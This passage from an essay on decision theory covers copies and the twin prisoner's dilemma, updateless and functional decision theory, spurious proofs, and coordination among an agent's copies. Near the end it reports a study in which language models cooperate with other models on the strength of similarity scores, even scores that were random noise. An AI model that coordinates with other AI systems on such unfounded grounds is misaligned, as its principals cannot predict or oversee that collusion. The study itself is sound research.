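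A poor replica is enough to raise the problem. Let *A* be the agent's probability that the replica matches him if he takes the thousand, let *B* be the same probability if he declines, and let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by that of the million. Measured in millions, declining is worth *B* and taking is worth (1 − *A*) + *r*. Declining has the higher evidential value when

$$\frac{A+B}{2}>\frac{1+r}{2}$$

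If value is proportional to money, the right-hand side is 0.5005. For an exact copy the left-hand side is 1.

Hofstadter's payoffs fit the comparison less neatly, because the transparent box would have to hold $2 when the opaque box is full and $1 when it is empty. The dominance argument still works, since a player gets $2 more by defecting if the other cooperates and $1 more if the other defects.

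Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike. Whether or not his partner leaves him the million, he is a thousand dollars richer for taking the thousand. By the same reasoning, a copy in Hofstadter's game should defect.

The usual reply is that the $2 gain is the difference between $3, which an exact copy can get, and $5, which it can't. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a causal agent goes wrong here because it imagines its own act changing while another run of the same procedure stays fixed. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that causal theorists have to imagine anything impossible. On his account, asking what would happen if an agent acted otherwise means considering a case in which its decision function gives the other output.

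That answer leads to a difficulty for exact copies. If the function returns "cooperate" in the imagined case, then a copy that still runs the function correctly also cooperates, and the dominance argument fails. To keep the other copy defecting, a causal theorist has to suppose that one of the two machines no longer runs *S* correctly. Machines do break, so this is possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares overstate their case when they call the causal agent's interventions impossible. But the agent would be choosing by imagining a breakdown that it doesn't expect. A causal theorist can accept this, because she values an act by the difference that act alone makes, with everything beyond its influence left as it was.

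### Who does better

In Schwarz's version of the game, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Schwarz agrees that people who stay silent fare better, since their twins stay silent too. He still holds that Twinky should confess, and he calls functional decision theory's advice in such cases "insane". He judges a theory by how well its followers do in each decision problem they face, however the problem arose, and confessing shortens Twinky's sentence whatever the clone does. In a parallel case about blackmail, he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises, and the same seems true here.

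Schwarz suggests that someone who wants to build successful agents could keep causal decision theory and change the agents' desires. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence becomes the dominant choice. Her silence cuts their total from ten years to two if the clone is silent, and the total is ten years either way if the clone confesses. This may be good advice for an engineer, but it replaces the problem with an easier one. The payoffs in a decision problem should include everything the agents care about, so two copies that care about each other still face the original dilemma whenever their utilities, with that concern included, have the same pattern.

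He also describes a case in which following the shared procedure seems to make an agent worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory's output were "no children", he probably wouldn't exist. He therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal agent in his place would stay childless and be happier. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because if the happier man's father had also reasoned causally, he would have stayed childless and the son would not exist.

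### Supposing an output that never occurs

Schwarz's more technical objection is that an agent whose program returns "cooperate" can evaluate "defect" only by supposing something mathematically false. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, for instance by supposing that there is a largest prime, and they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasoned the same way, "if *S* returned 'defect', each copy would get a million dollars" would be as acceptable as "each copy would get $1". The agent's probabilities would also be incoherent, because it would remain certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

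Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such suppositions are their theory's main weakness compared with causal decision theory. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. That comparison fits an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do better than one that has already proved what *S* returns.

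Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who defects. Such agents are possible, so no mathematics has to be false. Whether this gives the right answer depends on where the copy came from. If somebody copied the agent after its character had formed, a different character would have produced a different copy. But if two engineers wrote the same program independently, supposing that one agent had been different gives no reason to suppose that the other would have been.

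In the game between exact copies, the agent can avoid most of this trouble. It can replace both calls to *S* in the world program with one variable, *y*, which gives payoffs(*y*, *y*). Each copy then gets 3 if *y* is "cooperate" and 1 if *y* is "defect". This expression has a value for both options whichever one *S* returns, so no contradiction arises. The substitution is easy because *S* appears by name in both places.

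### Three routes to the same answer

Evidential, functional and updateless agents all cooperate with an exact copy, but they calculate the figures of 3 and 1 differently. In the table, *q* is the probability a causal agent assigns to the other copy cooperating.

| Theory | What changes when the agent imagines a different choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Its own act and the effects of that act | 3*q* | 1 + 4*q* |
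| Evidential | Everything its act is evidence about | 3 | 1 |
| Functional | The output of its decision function, wherever something computes it | 3 | 1 |
| Updateless | The policy, and with it every run that follows the policy | 3 | 1 |

The causal agent defects for every value of *q*, since defecting is always worth 1 + *q* more.

The functional and updateless calculations are almost the same here. This game has only one input, so choosing a whole mapping, as in McAllister's formula, amounts to choosing an action. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of their theory that also chooses policies, and that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. It also doesn't matter that a UDT agent doesn't update on its observations, because both copies observe the same thing and would have known beforehand that they would. A person can therefore accept the case for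 cooperating with a copy and still refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging.

An evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation would be excellent evidence that the copy cooperates. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes superrationality similarly, as cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent to make it more likely that the opponent cooperates. But a correlation can be evidence even when no shared calculation explains it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. Buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. If two unrelated programs had always made the same choice by coincidence, a functional agent would ignore the coincidence and defect, while an evidential agent that expected the pattern to continue might cooperate.

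The evidential calculation also depends on what the agent believes about itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If it believes it almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit it, so an evidential agent takes the $1. An evidential agent that is certain it will defect against its copy has a related problem, because it gives cooperating probability zero and ordinary conditioning fails for such an act. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this agent will do what it was certain it would do. Schwarz rejects that conclusion, since some accounts of probability allow conditioning on events of probability zero. A functional or updateless agent doesn't need such an account in this game, because it can put "cooperate" in place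 of both calls to *S* even if it was certain it would defect.

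## How alike two agents must be to count as copies

An agent can replace both players' choices with one variable only if the world program calls *S* by name in both places. The other player might instead run a rewritten version of *S*, or an unrelated program that usually gives the same answers. The table lists four relations between the two players' programs in a prisoner's dilemma, from strictest to loosest.

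| Relation | Example | What UDT can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same input | The world program calls *S* twice with the same string | The outputs are equal |
| Different code, provably the same function | One program checks its options in alphabetical order and the other in reverse, with the same rule for ties | The outputs are equal, once the agent has proved that the functions are the same |
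| Same output on the inputs at hand | The other program runs *S* in games for less than $1,000 and defects in all larger games | The outputs are equal in a small game, but the other player defects in a large one whatever *S* does |
| Correlated choices | Two programs with different code made the same choice in 95 of 100 earlier games | Nothing by proof, and at most a probability that the outputs match |

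Agreement on one input is enough only if it would hold whichever output *S* returned. A program that always cooperates matches *S* whenever *S* cooperates, but it would still cooperate if *S* defected, so *S* should defect against it. *S* has a reason to cooperate in small games with the program that runs *S* in those games, because *S* can derive from the code that their outputs are equal before it knows its own output.

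### Copies that nobody has marked

In Dai's worked examples, the letter *S* marks where the agent is. Nesov at first took this labeling to be part of the theory, and objected in a LessWrong discussion that UDT would overlook another agent with identical source code unless the problem statement identified it. Another participant asked whether a UDT agent would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if Omega ran a program *T* with the same code as *S* but a different name.

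Dai replied that *S* stands for the agent's actual source code. The agent's mathematical intuition is supposed to recognise copies, predictions and anything else logically related to it. Nesov accepted the correction, but Dai admitted that this approach had problems he didn't know how to solve.

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who has written about choice in a deterministic world, had already asked Dai what should count as a copy. Two computations might run on different hardware, use different algorithms, or disagree on inputs that don't arise. They might even match only after the inputs and outputs of one are translated into those of the other. Drescher thought this left a lot of latitude in calling two computations "logically equivalent".

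Drescher illustrated the problem using Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In Dai's world program, Omega makes its prediction by running *S*. Drescher wrote another world program in which Omega runs a constant program, *S*₁, that is in fact the same as *S*. If the agent holds *S*₁ fixed while it imagines a different output for *S*, it should take both boxes. The two world programs give the same payout for the output *S* actually returns and differ only for other outputs. Drescher worried that choosing Dai's version assumes the answer in advance.

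Dai answered that a real agent would consider all possible world programs and check which of them call it with its current inputs. A third participant said that if two world programs disagree about any possible output, the problem is underspecified. Drescher replied that the physical situation was fully specified, and that a decision theory is supposed to work out what would follow from the outputs *S* doesn't return. He seems right, because an agent that checks which world programs call it still needs a rule for deciding whether *S*₁ counts as a call.

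### Searching for proofs

Nesov and Slepnev tried to have the agent determine by logical deduction what counts as its copy. The agent first needs access to its own code, which it can get through quining, a technique that lets a program contain a complete description of itself. The agent could then search the world program for text that matches its code, but this would find only exact duplicates.

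Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives a Newcomb's problem in which matching text isn't enough. It looks roughly like this, with output 1 for taking only the opaque box and output 2 for taking both:

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    transparent = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + transparent
```

The predictor runs agent2(), which always returns the same output as agent() but may not resemble it otherwise. An agent that looked only for its own text would find it in the line about the transparent box and take both boxes. Nesov concludes that the agent should deduce where its choice matters, and that the problem statement shouldn't list those places.

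Slepnev had described a program that does this in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). Both agent() and world() are deterministic, and the agent has their source code. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "agent() = *a* implies world() = *u*", then outputs the action from the theorem with the highest *u*. In Newcomb's problem it can prove that output 1 implies $1,000,000 and output 2 implies $1,000, so it outputs 1. If the predictor runs agent2(), the agent also has to prove that agent2() and agent() return the same thing.

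The agent returns only one output, so one of these theorems has a false premise. Anything follows from a false premise, but Slepnev argues that the agent still can't prove that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars. Suppose the agent could prove that it doesn't output 2. It could then prove that output 2 implies an enormous utility, and because it picks the highest utility it finds, it would output 2. The proof system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, and the length limit leaves room for the extra steps, the agent can't prove that it doesn't output 2.

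In a prisoner's dilemma with its copy, Slepnev's agent always finishes its search, because it checks only the finitely many proofs up to a given length and never runs the world program. If each copy simulated the other, they would run forever. Short proofs show that cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates. If the other player runs a second program, agent2(), the agent must also prove that the two programs agree, and it may fail to recognize a copy because that proof exceeds the length limit.

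People can't inspect their own source code. Dai suggested that a person might count every being with the same experiences and memories as a copy. Another participant replied that he and Bob could share all their memories while a hidden program made only one of them defect. He thought it might be better to ask whether the reasoning that leads to a choice would also occur to Bob and convince him.

### Valid proofs that mislead

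Slepnev's agent examines every proof within its limit before it acts. An agent that acts on the first suitable proof can go badly wrong, as he shows in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. A helper program supplies it with a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The helper searches for a proof of this statement, *X*:

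> If the agent takes action 1, it gets 5. If it doesn't take action 1, it gets at most 5.

Suppose *X* has a proof. The helper finds it, the agent checks it, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. The first half of *X* is then true, and the second half is also true because its premise is false. A proof of *X* would therefore make *X* true, and the proof system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X*" can also prove *X*. So the proof exists, and the agent takes 5 instead of 10 even though every step is valid.

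This can happen even without a malicious helper. If the branch that pays 10 contains a long calculation, a genuine proof that it is better has to include the steps of that calculation, while the spurious proof can leave them out and may be shorter. A program sensibly designed to try short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the danger. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose a module assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both statements are true, and rewarding the module for accuracy wouldn't expose the fault.

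Nesov proposed a repair known as playing chicken with the universe. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take a certain action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. A system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof, so the agent never gets the false premise that would mislead it.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines idealised agents that can find out whether any statement is provable and that know the order in which they consider possible utilities. Benson-Tilsen proves that such an agent is guaranteed to take the best action if and only if, for every action, the first utility it considers is at least as high as any it could get. This search order has the same effect as playing chicken. He isn't fully satisfied with it, because the agent undermines its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

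If the payoff depends only on the agent's action, the agent can use a simpler method that involves no false premises. It can substitute other programs for itself in the world program and calculate what each would earn. Benson-Tilsen doesn't use this method because he wants to understand agents that recognise their copies by deduction. Substituting a new program for agent() would leave agent2() unchanged, so the agent would miss the copy. Finding copies that nobody has marked requires reasoning from the false premises.

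### Source code or origin

An agent might also do better to ignore a copy of itself. *Identity and quining in UDT*, by Vanessa Kosoy (Squark on LessWrong), changes Newcomb's problem so that Omega simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. A UDT player recognises the simulated agent as itself, takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. A causal player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because Omega filled the opaque box after the simulated UDT agent took only that one. Kosoy argues that a UDT agent would choose to modify itself here.

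According to Kosoy, the mistake is to identify an agent by its source code. A programmer who builds an agent knows where it is, for example inside a certain robot, and has no reason to let it treat every program that shares its code as itself. Kosoy proposes that the agent should instead consider what would happen if its precursor (the programmer or program that made it) had produced a different successor. In her problem, the precursor can't affect Omega's simulation by installing a different program in the player, so the player should take both boxes.

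One commenter objected that Omega can construct a problem to defeat any algorithm, so an algorithm's failure on one such problem proves little. Another imagined a world that destroys any machine running a given algorithm. Kosoy replied that a decision theory can't be expected to handle problems that penalize an agent for the algorithm it runs, but that the payoff in her problem depends only on what the player decides.

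Dai objected that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could calculate what the precursor actually produced, and would then have to reason from premises it knew to be false. Kosoy suggested limiting this part of the calculation to the precursor's computing power. Another commenter thought that agents defined by their origin would fail to cooperate with copies of themselves. Kosoy answered that two agents with symmetric precursors would cooperate, because what one precursor does determines what the other does.

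A UDT player wouldn't gain by taking both boxes in Kosoy's problem, since the simulated agent would do the same and the opaque box would be empty. A builder can get the extra thousand only by installing some other program. The example gives a builder a reason not to build a UDT agent, but it doesn't show that the player makes a mistake. Dai compared it to an older problem, in which most agents in the universe are UDT agents that cooperate with strangers, and humans might do better to build something that defects.

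### When a small difference breaks the link

Logical counterfactuals are suppositions about what would follow if a program returned a different output. A LessWrong contributor argued that they are too brittle for real agents, because deduction is all-or-nothing. Renaming a variable does no harm, because the program still computes the same function. But real agents can only approximate UDT's calculation, and they will do it in different ways. Suppose one agent estimates expected utilities from 1,000 random samples and another from 1,001. They compute different functions, so when one agent supposes that its own function returns "defect", it can deduce nothing about the other's choice. It holds that choice fixed and defects, even if the two agents almost always agree.

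The proposed repair is to use ordinary conditional probability:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{o}P(o\mid S\text{ follows }\pi)\,U(o)$$

Benson-Tilsen in fact describes Dai's original theory in this way, as conditioning on the statement that the algorithm follows a given policy. The agent then needs only a probability *q* that the other player's choice matches its own. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating earns 3 if the choices match and 0 otherwise, while defecting earns 1 if they match and 5 otherwise:

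$$EU(\text{cooperate})=3q\qquad EU(\text{defect})=q+5(1-q)=5-4q$$

Cooperating is better if *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Suppose each agent independently reaches the answer of an ideal UDT agent 90% of the time, and that before deciding, both answers seem equally likely to be the ideal one. The choices then match with probability *q* = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so both agents should cooperate. If each is right only 80% of the time, *q* falls to 0.68 and both should defect.

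This version degrades gradually as the agents become less alike, but it still depends on them being similar enough. Two designers who start from different principles may produce agents whose choices are only weakly correlated. Like evidential decision theory, this version also counts coincidental correlations.

The original version may also be less fragile than the argument suggests. A prisoner's dilemma is so simple that two approximate agents might both work out the ideal answer exactly, which would restore the logical link. One reader pointed out that a diagram of programs and their effects is only a practical model, and that different agents may reasonably draw it differently. A modeller could therefore treat two nearly identical programs as one, but would still have to decide how similar they must be.

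### Equilibria with correlated choices

The calculation with *q* takes the correlation as given. Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher, studied which correlations are consistent with both players choosing well. As *Dependency equilibria* (2024) recounts, he introduced the concept in 2003 to rationalise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It starts from a joint probability distribution *p* over the players' combined actions. If the row player chooses *a*, its conditional expected payoff is

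$$E(a)=\sum_{b}p(b\mid a)\,u(a,b)$$

where *b* runs over the column player's actions. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, every action with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff. In a Nash equilibrium the players act independently, so *p*(*b* | *a*) is the same for every *a*.

With Hofstadter's payoffs, one dependency equilibrium assigns probability 5/14 to mutual cooperation, 5/14 to mutual defection, and 1/7 to each of the two mismatches. Whichever action a player chooses, the other player matches it with probability 5/7. Cooperating and defecting therefore have the same expected payoff, 15/7 (about 2.14), so neither player has a reason to prefer one action over the other.

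The conditional payoff of defecting is undefined if both players are certain to cooperate. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that Spohn's definition handles such cases with a limit. Suppose mutual defection has a small probability ε and each mismatch has the much smaller probability ε². As ε shrinks, the conditional payoff approaches 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

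Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition. *Elliptic curves in game theory* proves that this holds for every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two actions. The concept shows that cooperation can be consistent with good choices, but it gives two players no way to tell which correlation they have. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, quote Spohn's own warning that computing these equilibria "seems to be a messy business". For games with more players, *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) uses a graph to specify which players' choices may depend on one another.

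### Agents that can see how similar they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues let similarity affect the players' behaviour directly. Two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf, and before acting, each policy receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each person chooses a threshold, and her policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

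If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one person lowers hers by a small amount *d*. The gap is now *d*, so the other policy defects with probability *d*, which lowers her expected payoff by 3*d*. Her own policy defects with probability 2*d*, because the observed difference has risen while her threshold has fallen, and this raises her expected payoff by 2*d*. Her expected payoff is now 3 − *d*, so she does better by keeping her threshold at 1.

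This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the two people who submit the policies. A causal decision theorist can accept every step of the argument, since lowering a policy's threshold causes the other policy to receive a larger difference as input. There are still equilibria in which both policies always defect, and others in which both use the same lower threshold and cooperate only some of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove more generally that, given a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player more than the worst the other could force on it.

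They then trained neural networks to play such games. Networks that started at random and repeatedly learned the best response to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks that were first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine large language models in a single prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a figure from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player, and sampled ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity, but in none at 100% similarity.

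Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose the same action, which leads to the calculation with *q*. Kundu and colleagues propose a slightly different equilibrium. Both players start with the same strategy, and if one changes it, the other makes the same change with probability *b*. The strategy is an equilibrium if neither player can then expect to gain by changing it. This is a Nash equilibrium when *b* = 0 and describes exact copies when *b* = 1.

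With Hofstadter's payoffs, a player who starts from mutual cooperation and considers defecting with probability *d* expects

$$3+2d-3bd-bd^2$$

No such change is worthwhile if *b* is at least 2/3. This threshold is lower than 5/7 because *b* measures how likely the other player is to join in a change of strategy, while *q* measures how likely the final choices are to match.

A similarity score doesn't directly give either number. Two models could agree on 95% of science questions and still choose differently in a dilemma. Yet Kundu and colleagues found that models' cooperation hardly depended on which subject the similarity test covered, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. When models compared their own reasoning with another model's, they consistently judged the two to be highly similar. The models' willingness to cooperate is therefore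 poor evidence that they are similar enough for cooperation to benefit them.

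## Copies that receive different information

Two runs of the same program can act differently if they receive different inputs. In 2010, Dai described a game in which this causes UDT1 to fail. Omega tells an agent that there are now two copies of it, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number, can't talk to the other, and must choose option A or option B. Each gets $10 if they choose different options, and nothing otherwise.

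The numbers make the game easy to win, since copy 1 can take A and copy 2 can take B. Without them, the copies could do no better than choose by coin toss, which would earn each $5 on average.

UDT1 looks for the best output on the one input it has received. Copy 1 therefore compares what would follow if *S* returned A on input 1 with what would follow if it returned B. This comparison was simple in the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies because both calls to *S* had the same input. Here the payoff also depends on what *S* returns on input 2, which is a different calculation.

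Dai tries both ways of linking the two calculations. Suppose first that if copy 1 returns A, copy 2 also returns A. By symmetry, if copy 1 returns B, so does copy 2, and neither option earns anything. Now suppose that if copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B. By symmetry, if copy 1 returns B, copy 2 returns A. Either option would then earn $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and may as well return A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so both get nothing. The supposed link was therefore false, since it required the copies to return different answers.

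Until then, Dai had often described UDT1 as finding the best function from inputs to outputs. He had assumed an agent would find that function by choosing the best output for each input separately.

### Choosing the whole mapping

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses the whole mapping *f* before it looks up the output for its own input *X*. In the notation of McAllister's formula, with *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) for the probability of history *E* if the agent returns *Y* on *X*, the two rules are

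$$\text{UDT1:}\quad \text{return } \arg\max_{Y}\sum_{E}M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

$$\text{UDT1.1:}\quad f^{*}=\arg\max_{f}\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E),\quad\text{then return } f^{*}(X)$$

In Dai's game there are four mappings.

| Mapping | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | A | A | $0 |
| *f*₂ | B | B | $0 |
| *f*₃ | A | B | $10 |
| *f*₄ | B | A | $10 |

The agent is indifferent between *f*₃ and *f*₄, so it takes the one that comes first in its list. Copy 1 looks up *f*₃(1) and returns A, while copy 2 looks up *f*₃(2) and returns B.

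Both copies have to break the tie the same way. If copy 1 followed *f*₃ and copy 2 followed *f*₄, both would return A and get nothing. If each copy tossed its own coin to choose between the two mappings, they would agree only half the time and average $5, the same as if they had no numbers. Copies of a deterministic program will agree as long as the order of the list doesn't depend on the input.

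UDT1 can also fail when there is a single best mapping. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on LessWrong, describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. Somebody simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays it nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose that on seeing heads, a UDT1 agent believes it would have chosen $10 on tails with probability *r*, whatever it chooses now. Its expected payoff is then 10*r* dollars for choosing $10 and 20(1 − *r*) dollars for choosing $20, so it takes the $10 if *r* is above 2/3. UDT1.1 compares the mappings and always takes the $20.

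An agent can safely choose each output separately when the outputs don't interact. In the urn example, the total score was a sum of parts that the agent could maximise one at a time. In Dai's game, however, the value of returning A on one input depends entirely on what the agent returns on the other.

Dai suspected that timeless decision theory had the same fault, though he wasn't sure. The version of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory that chooses policies can avoid it.

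### The dispute over mathematical intuition

McAllister didn't think the game required a new theory, and he specified a mathematical intuition with which UDT1 wins the game. With this intuition, run 1 is certain that run 2 will return B whatever run 1 does, and run 2 is certain that run 1 will return A. Run 1 therefore expects A to earn each copy $10 and B to earn nothing, so it returns A. Run 2 returns B by the same kind of calculation.

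Nesov called this cheating. Anyone who can fill in the probabilities by hand can make a UDT1 agent take any available action. In his view, mathematical intuition should be a general algorithm that its designer can't adjust for each game to produce the answer she already believes is right.

McAllister then tried to derive his probabilities from general conditions. He required the intuition to be certain about what would follow from each output, and to be right about what actually happens. He also required it to be right about what would happen if somebody changed the output on one input but not the other. Run 1 can hold four sets of beliefs about run 2.

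| Run 2's output if run 1 returns A | Run 2's output if run 1 returns B | Run 1's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | A | Meets the conditions, and each copy gets $10 |
| A | A | B | Meets the conditions, and each copy gets $10 |
| B | A | Tie at $10 | Fails, because run 2's output wouldn't really change with run 1's |
| A | B | Tie at $0 | Fails, because run 1 expects nothing and gets $10 |

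Every intuition that meets the conditions wins, and McAllister hadn't told the agent in advance which outputs would do so. But two intuitions remain, so the designer needs a rule to choose between them, such as alphabetical order. Nesov asked why an intuition should be certain of either when the problem favours neither. He thought it should be uncertain, although slightly unequal probabilities might be enough to decide between them.

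McAllister's conditions work less well in the coin game. Suppose each run is certain that the other will choose $10 and that its own choice won't change this. Each run then expects $10 if it chooses $10 and nothing if it chooses $20, so both choose $10. They are right about what happens, and also about what would happen if only one of them changed its answer. The agent therefore meets all three conditions but earns half of what it could. McAllister expected that other problems would require something subtler than his condition about changed outputs.

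Dai had given a method for finding a winning choice in the same post, and he replied to his critics that finding one had never been the difficulty. He wanted to know whether an algorithm meant for every decision problem could find the choice from logical correlations alone. One participant asked why that would be desirable, since surely the goal is just to make the right decisions.

That is a fair response when a single agent can choose the mapping for all its copies, but Nesov gave a reason to want more. It is clear how an agent that hasn't yet received a number can settle what both copies will do. It is much less clear how a copy that has received one number can affect a copy that has received another. Two agents with nothing in common could face the same coordination problem, with no earlier self to choose for both. Nesov expected there to be a solution that works after the agents have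 received their numbers, but he didn't have one.

### Two games with buttons

Slepnev and Abram Demski later disagreed about what UDT1.1 had added. Demski suggested that it was basically a way of breaking ties. Slepnev answered that every decision theory needs a rule for ties, and changed Dai's game so that both copies prefer the outcome in which copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B. This removes the tie between the winning mappings, but Slepnev thought UDT1 would still fail.

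His reason depends on treating UDT1 as a proof-searching agent. On receiving *X*, it looks for theorems of the form "if all my instances that receive *X* take this action, the utility is *u*". Copy 1 has no obvious way to prove such a theorem, because the utility also depends on an instance that receives a different input. UDT1.1 looks for theorems about whole mappings instead, and a whole mapping determines the utility.

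Slepnev illustrated the difference with two games. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons, and they win or lose together.

- In the matching game, both win $100 if both press button 1, and $200 if both press button 2. They win nothing if they press different buttons.
- In the obedience game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both players obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does.

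The matching game has more than one equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone when both press button 1 or both press button 2. UDT1 can still solve it if Alice and Bob run the same program on the same input, because it can prove that pressing button 2 yields $200. The obedience game has only one equilibrium, in which both obey. But a UDT1 player who receives the instruction "press 1" can't easily prove what obeying would yield, because the other player may have received a different instruction. Slepnev concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable but has nothing to do with selecting among them.

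Demski thought that a UDT1 agent should obey in the obedience game unless it believed that its own obedience made the other player less likely to obey. Suppose the instructions differ, and let *s* be the probability that the other player obeys if the agent does, and *t* the probability if the agent doesn't. Obeying is worth 100 + 400*s* dollars and disobeying is worth 100*t* dollars. So obeying is better even if it makes the other player less likely to obey, unless *s* = 0 and *t* = 1, which means the agent is certain that the other player will do the opposite of what it does. An agent that uses probabilities instead of exact proofs therefore has little trouble with this game.

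Demski was more worried about the matching game. UDT1 might well succeed there, but only if it assumes the right correlation between the players, and he saw nothing in the theory to guarantee that it would. He also argued that the best overall policy is always a Nash equilibrium between the agent's instances, so choosing that policy can be seen as selecting an equilibrium.

Slepnev recognised that they had been discussing different versions of UDT1. He preferred proofs because they made it possible to distinguish what the theories do from what one hopes they would do, and he accepted that this distinction might blur once probabilities replaced proofs. UDT1.1 handles both problems in the coin game, where the two runs receive different inputs, as in the obedience game, and could settle on either $10 or $20, as in the matching game.

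### Local and global optima

Demski's argument drew on a result from Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, which models a decision problem as an environment that moves from state to state. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent has no memory, so its action can depend only on its current observation.

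Taylor tests a policy the way the absent-minded driver could check his plan at an intersection. Each instance weights its possible locations by how often the policy leads there, following the self-indication assumption (the "SIA" in her title). The policy is locally optimal if no instance could do better by taking a different action just once. Taylor proves that every policy UDT would choose passes this test, but that a policy can pass without being the best.

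The first half of the result follows from the slope of the utility function. Tewolde and colleagues express the connection as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \mu(a\mid I)}=\mathrm{Fr}(I)\cdot EU(a\mid I)$$

Here Fr(*I*) is the expected number of times the agent reaches information set *I*, and *EU*(*a* | *I*) is the expected utility of taking action *a* there once. If one action is better than those the policy uses at *I*, the agent can raise its overall utility by giving that action slightly more probability, so the policy isn't optimal. But the slope measures only the effect of small changes, so a policy may pass this test at a local maximum that isn't the global maximum, or even at a local minimum.

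One reader illustrated this by changing the absent-minded driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the road. If the driver continues with probability *p*, he expects 1 − *p* + 2*p*². His best policy is to always continue, which earns 2. But always exiting also passes the test. A driver with that policy knows he is at the first intersection, and if he continued once, he would exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1. Continuing with probability 1/4 passes too, although it earns 0.875, less than any other policy. The reader thought this made the reasoning behind the test implausible, even though Taylor proved that the best policy passes the test.

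Game theorists had studied similar tests under the name "multiselves". Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, trace the idea to the economist Robert Strotz, who used it in 1955. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a forgetful player as a team of instances who act independently on the player's behalf. In a multiselves equilibrium, no instance can improve the result by changing its own behaviour while the others' behaviour stays the same.

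*Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example with the same structure as the coin game. A player chooses left or right, forgets her choice, and then chooses again. She gets 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice, and 0 for one of each. Going left twice is an equilibrium because each self expects the other to go left. It would still be an equilibrium if the 2 were a million, so a multiselves equilibrium can be worse than the best policy by any factor.

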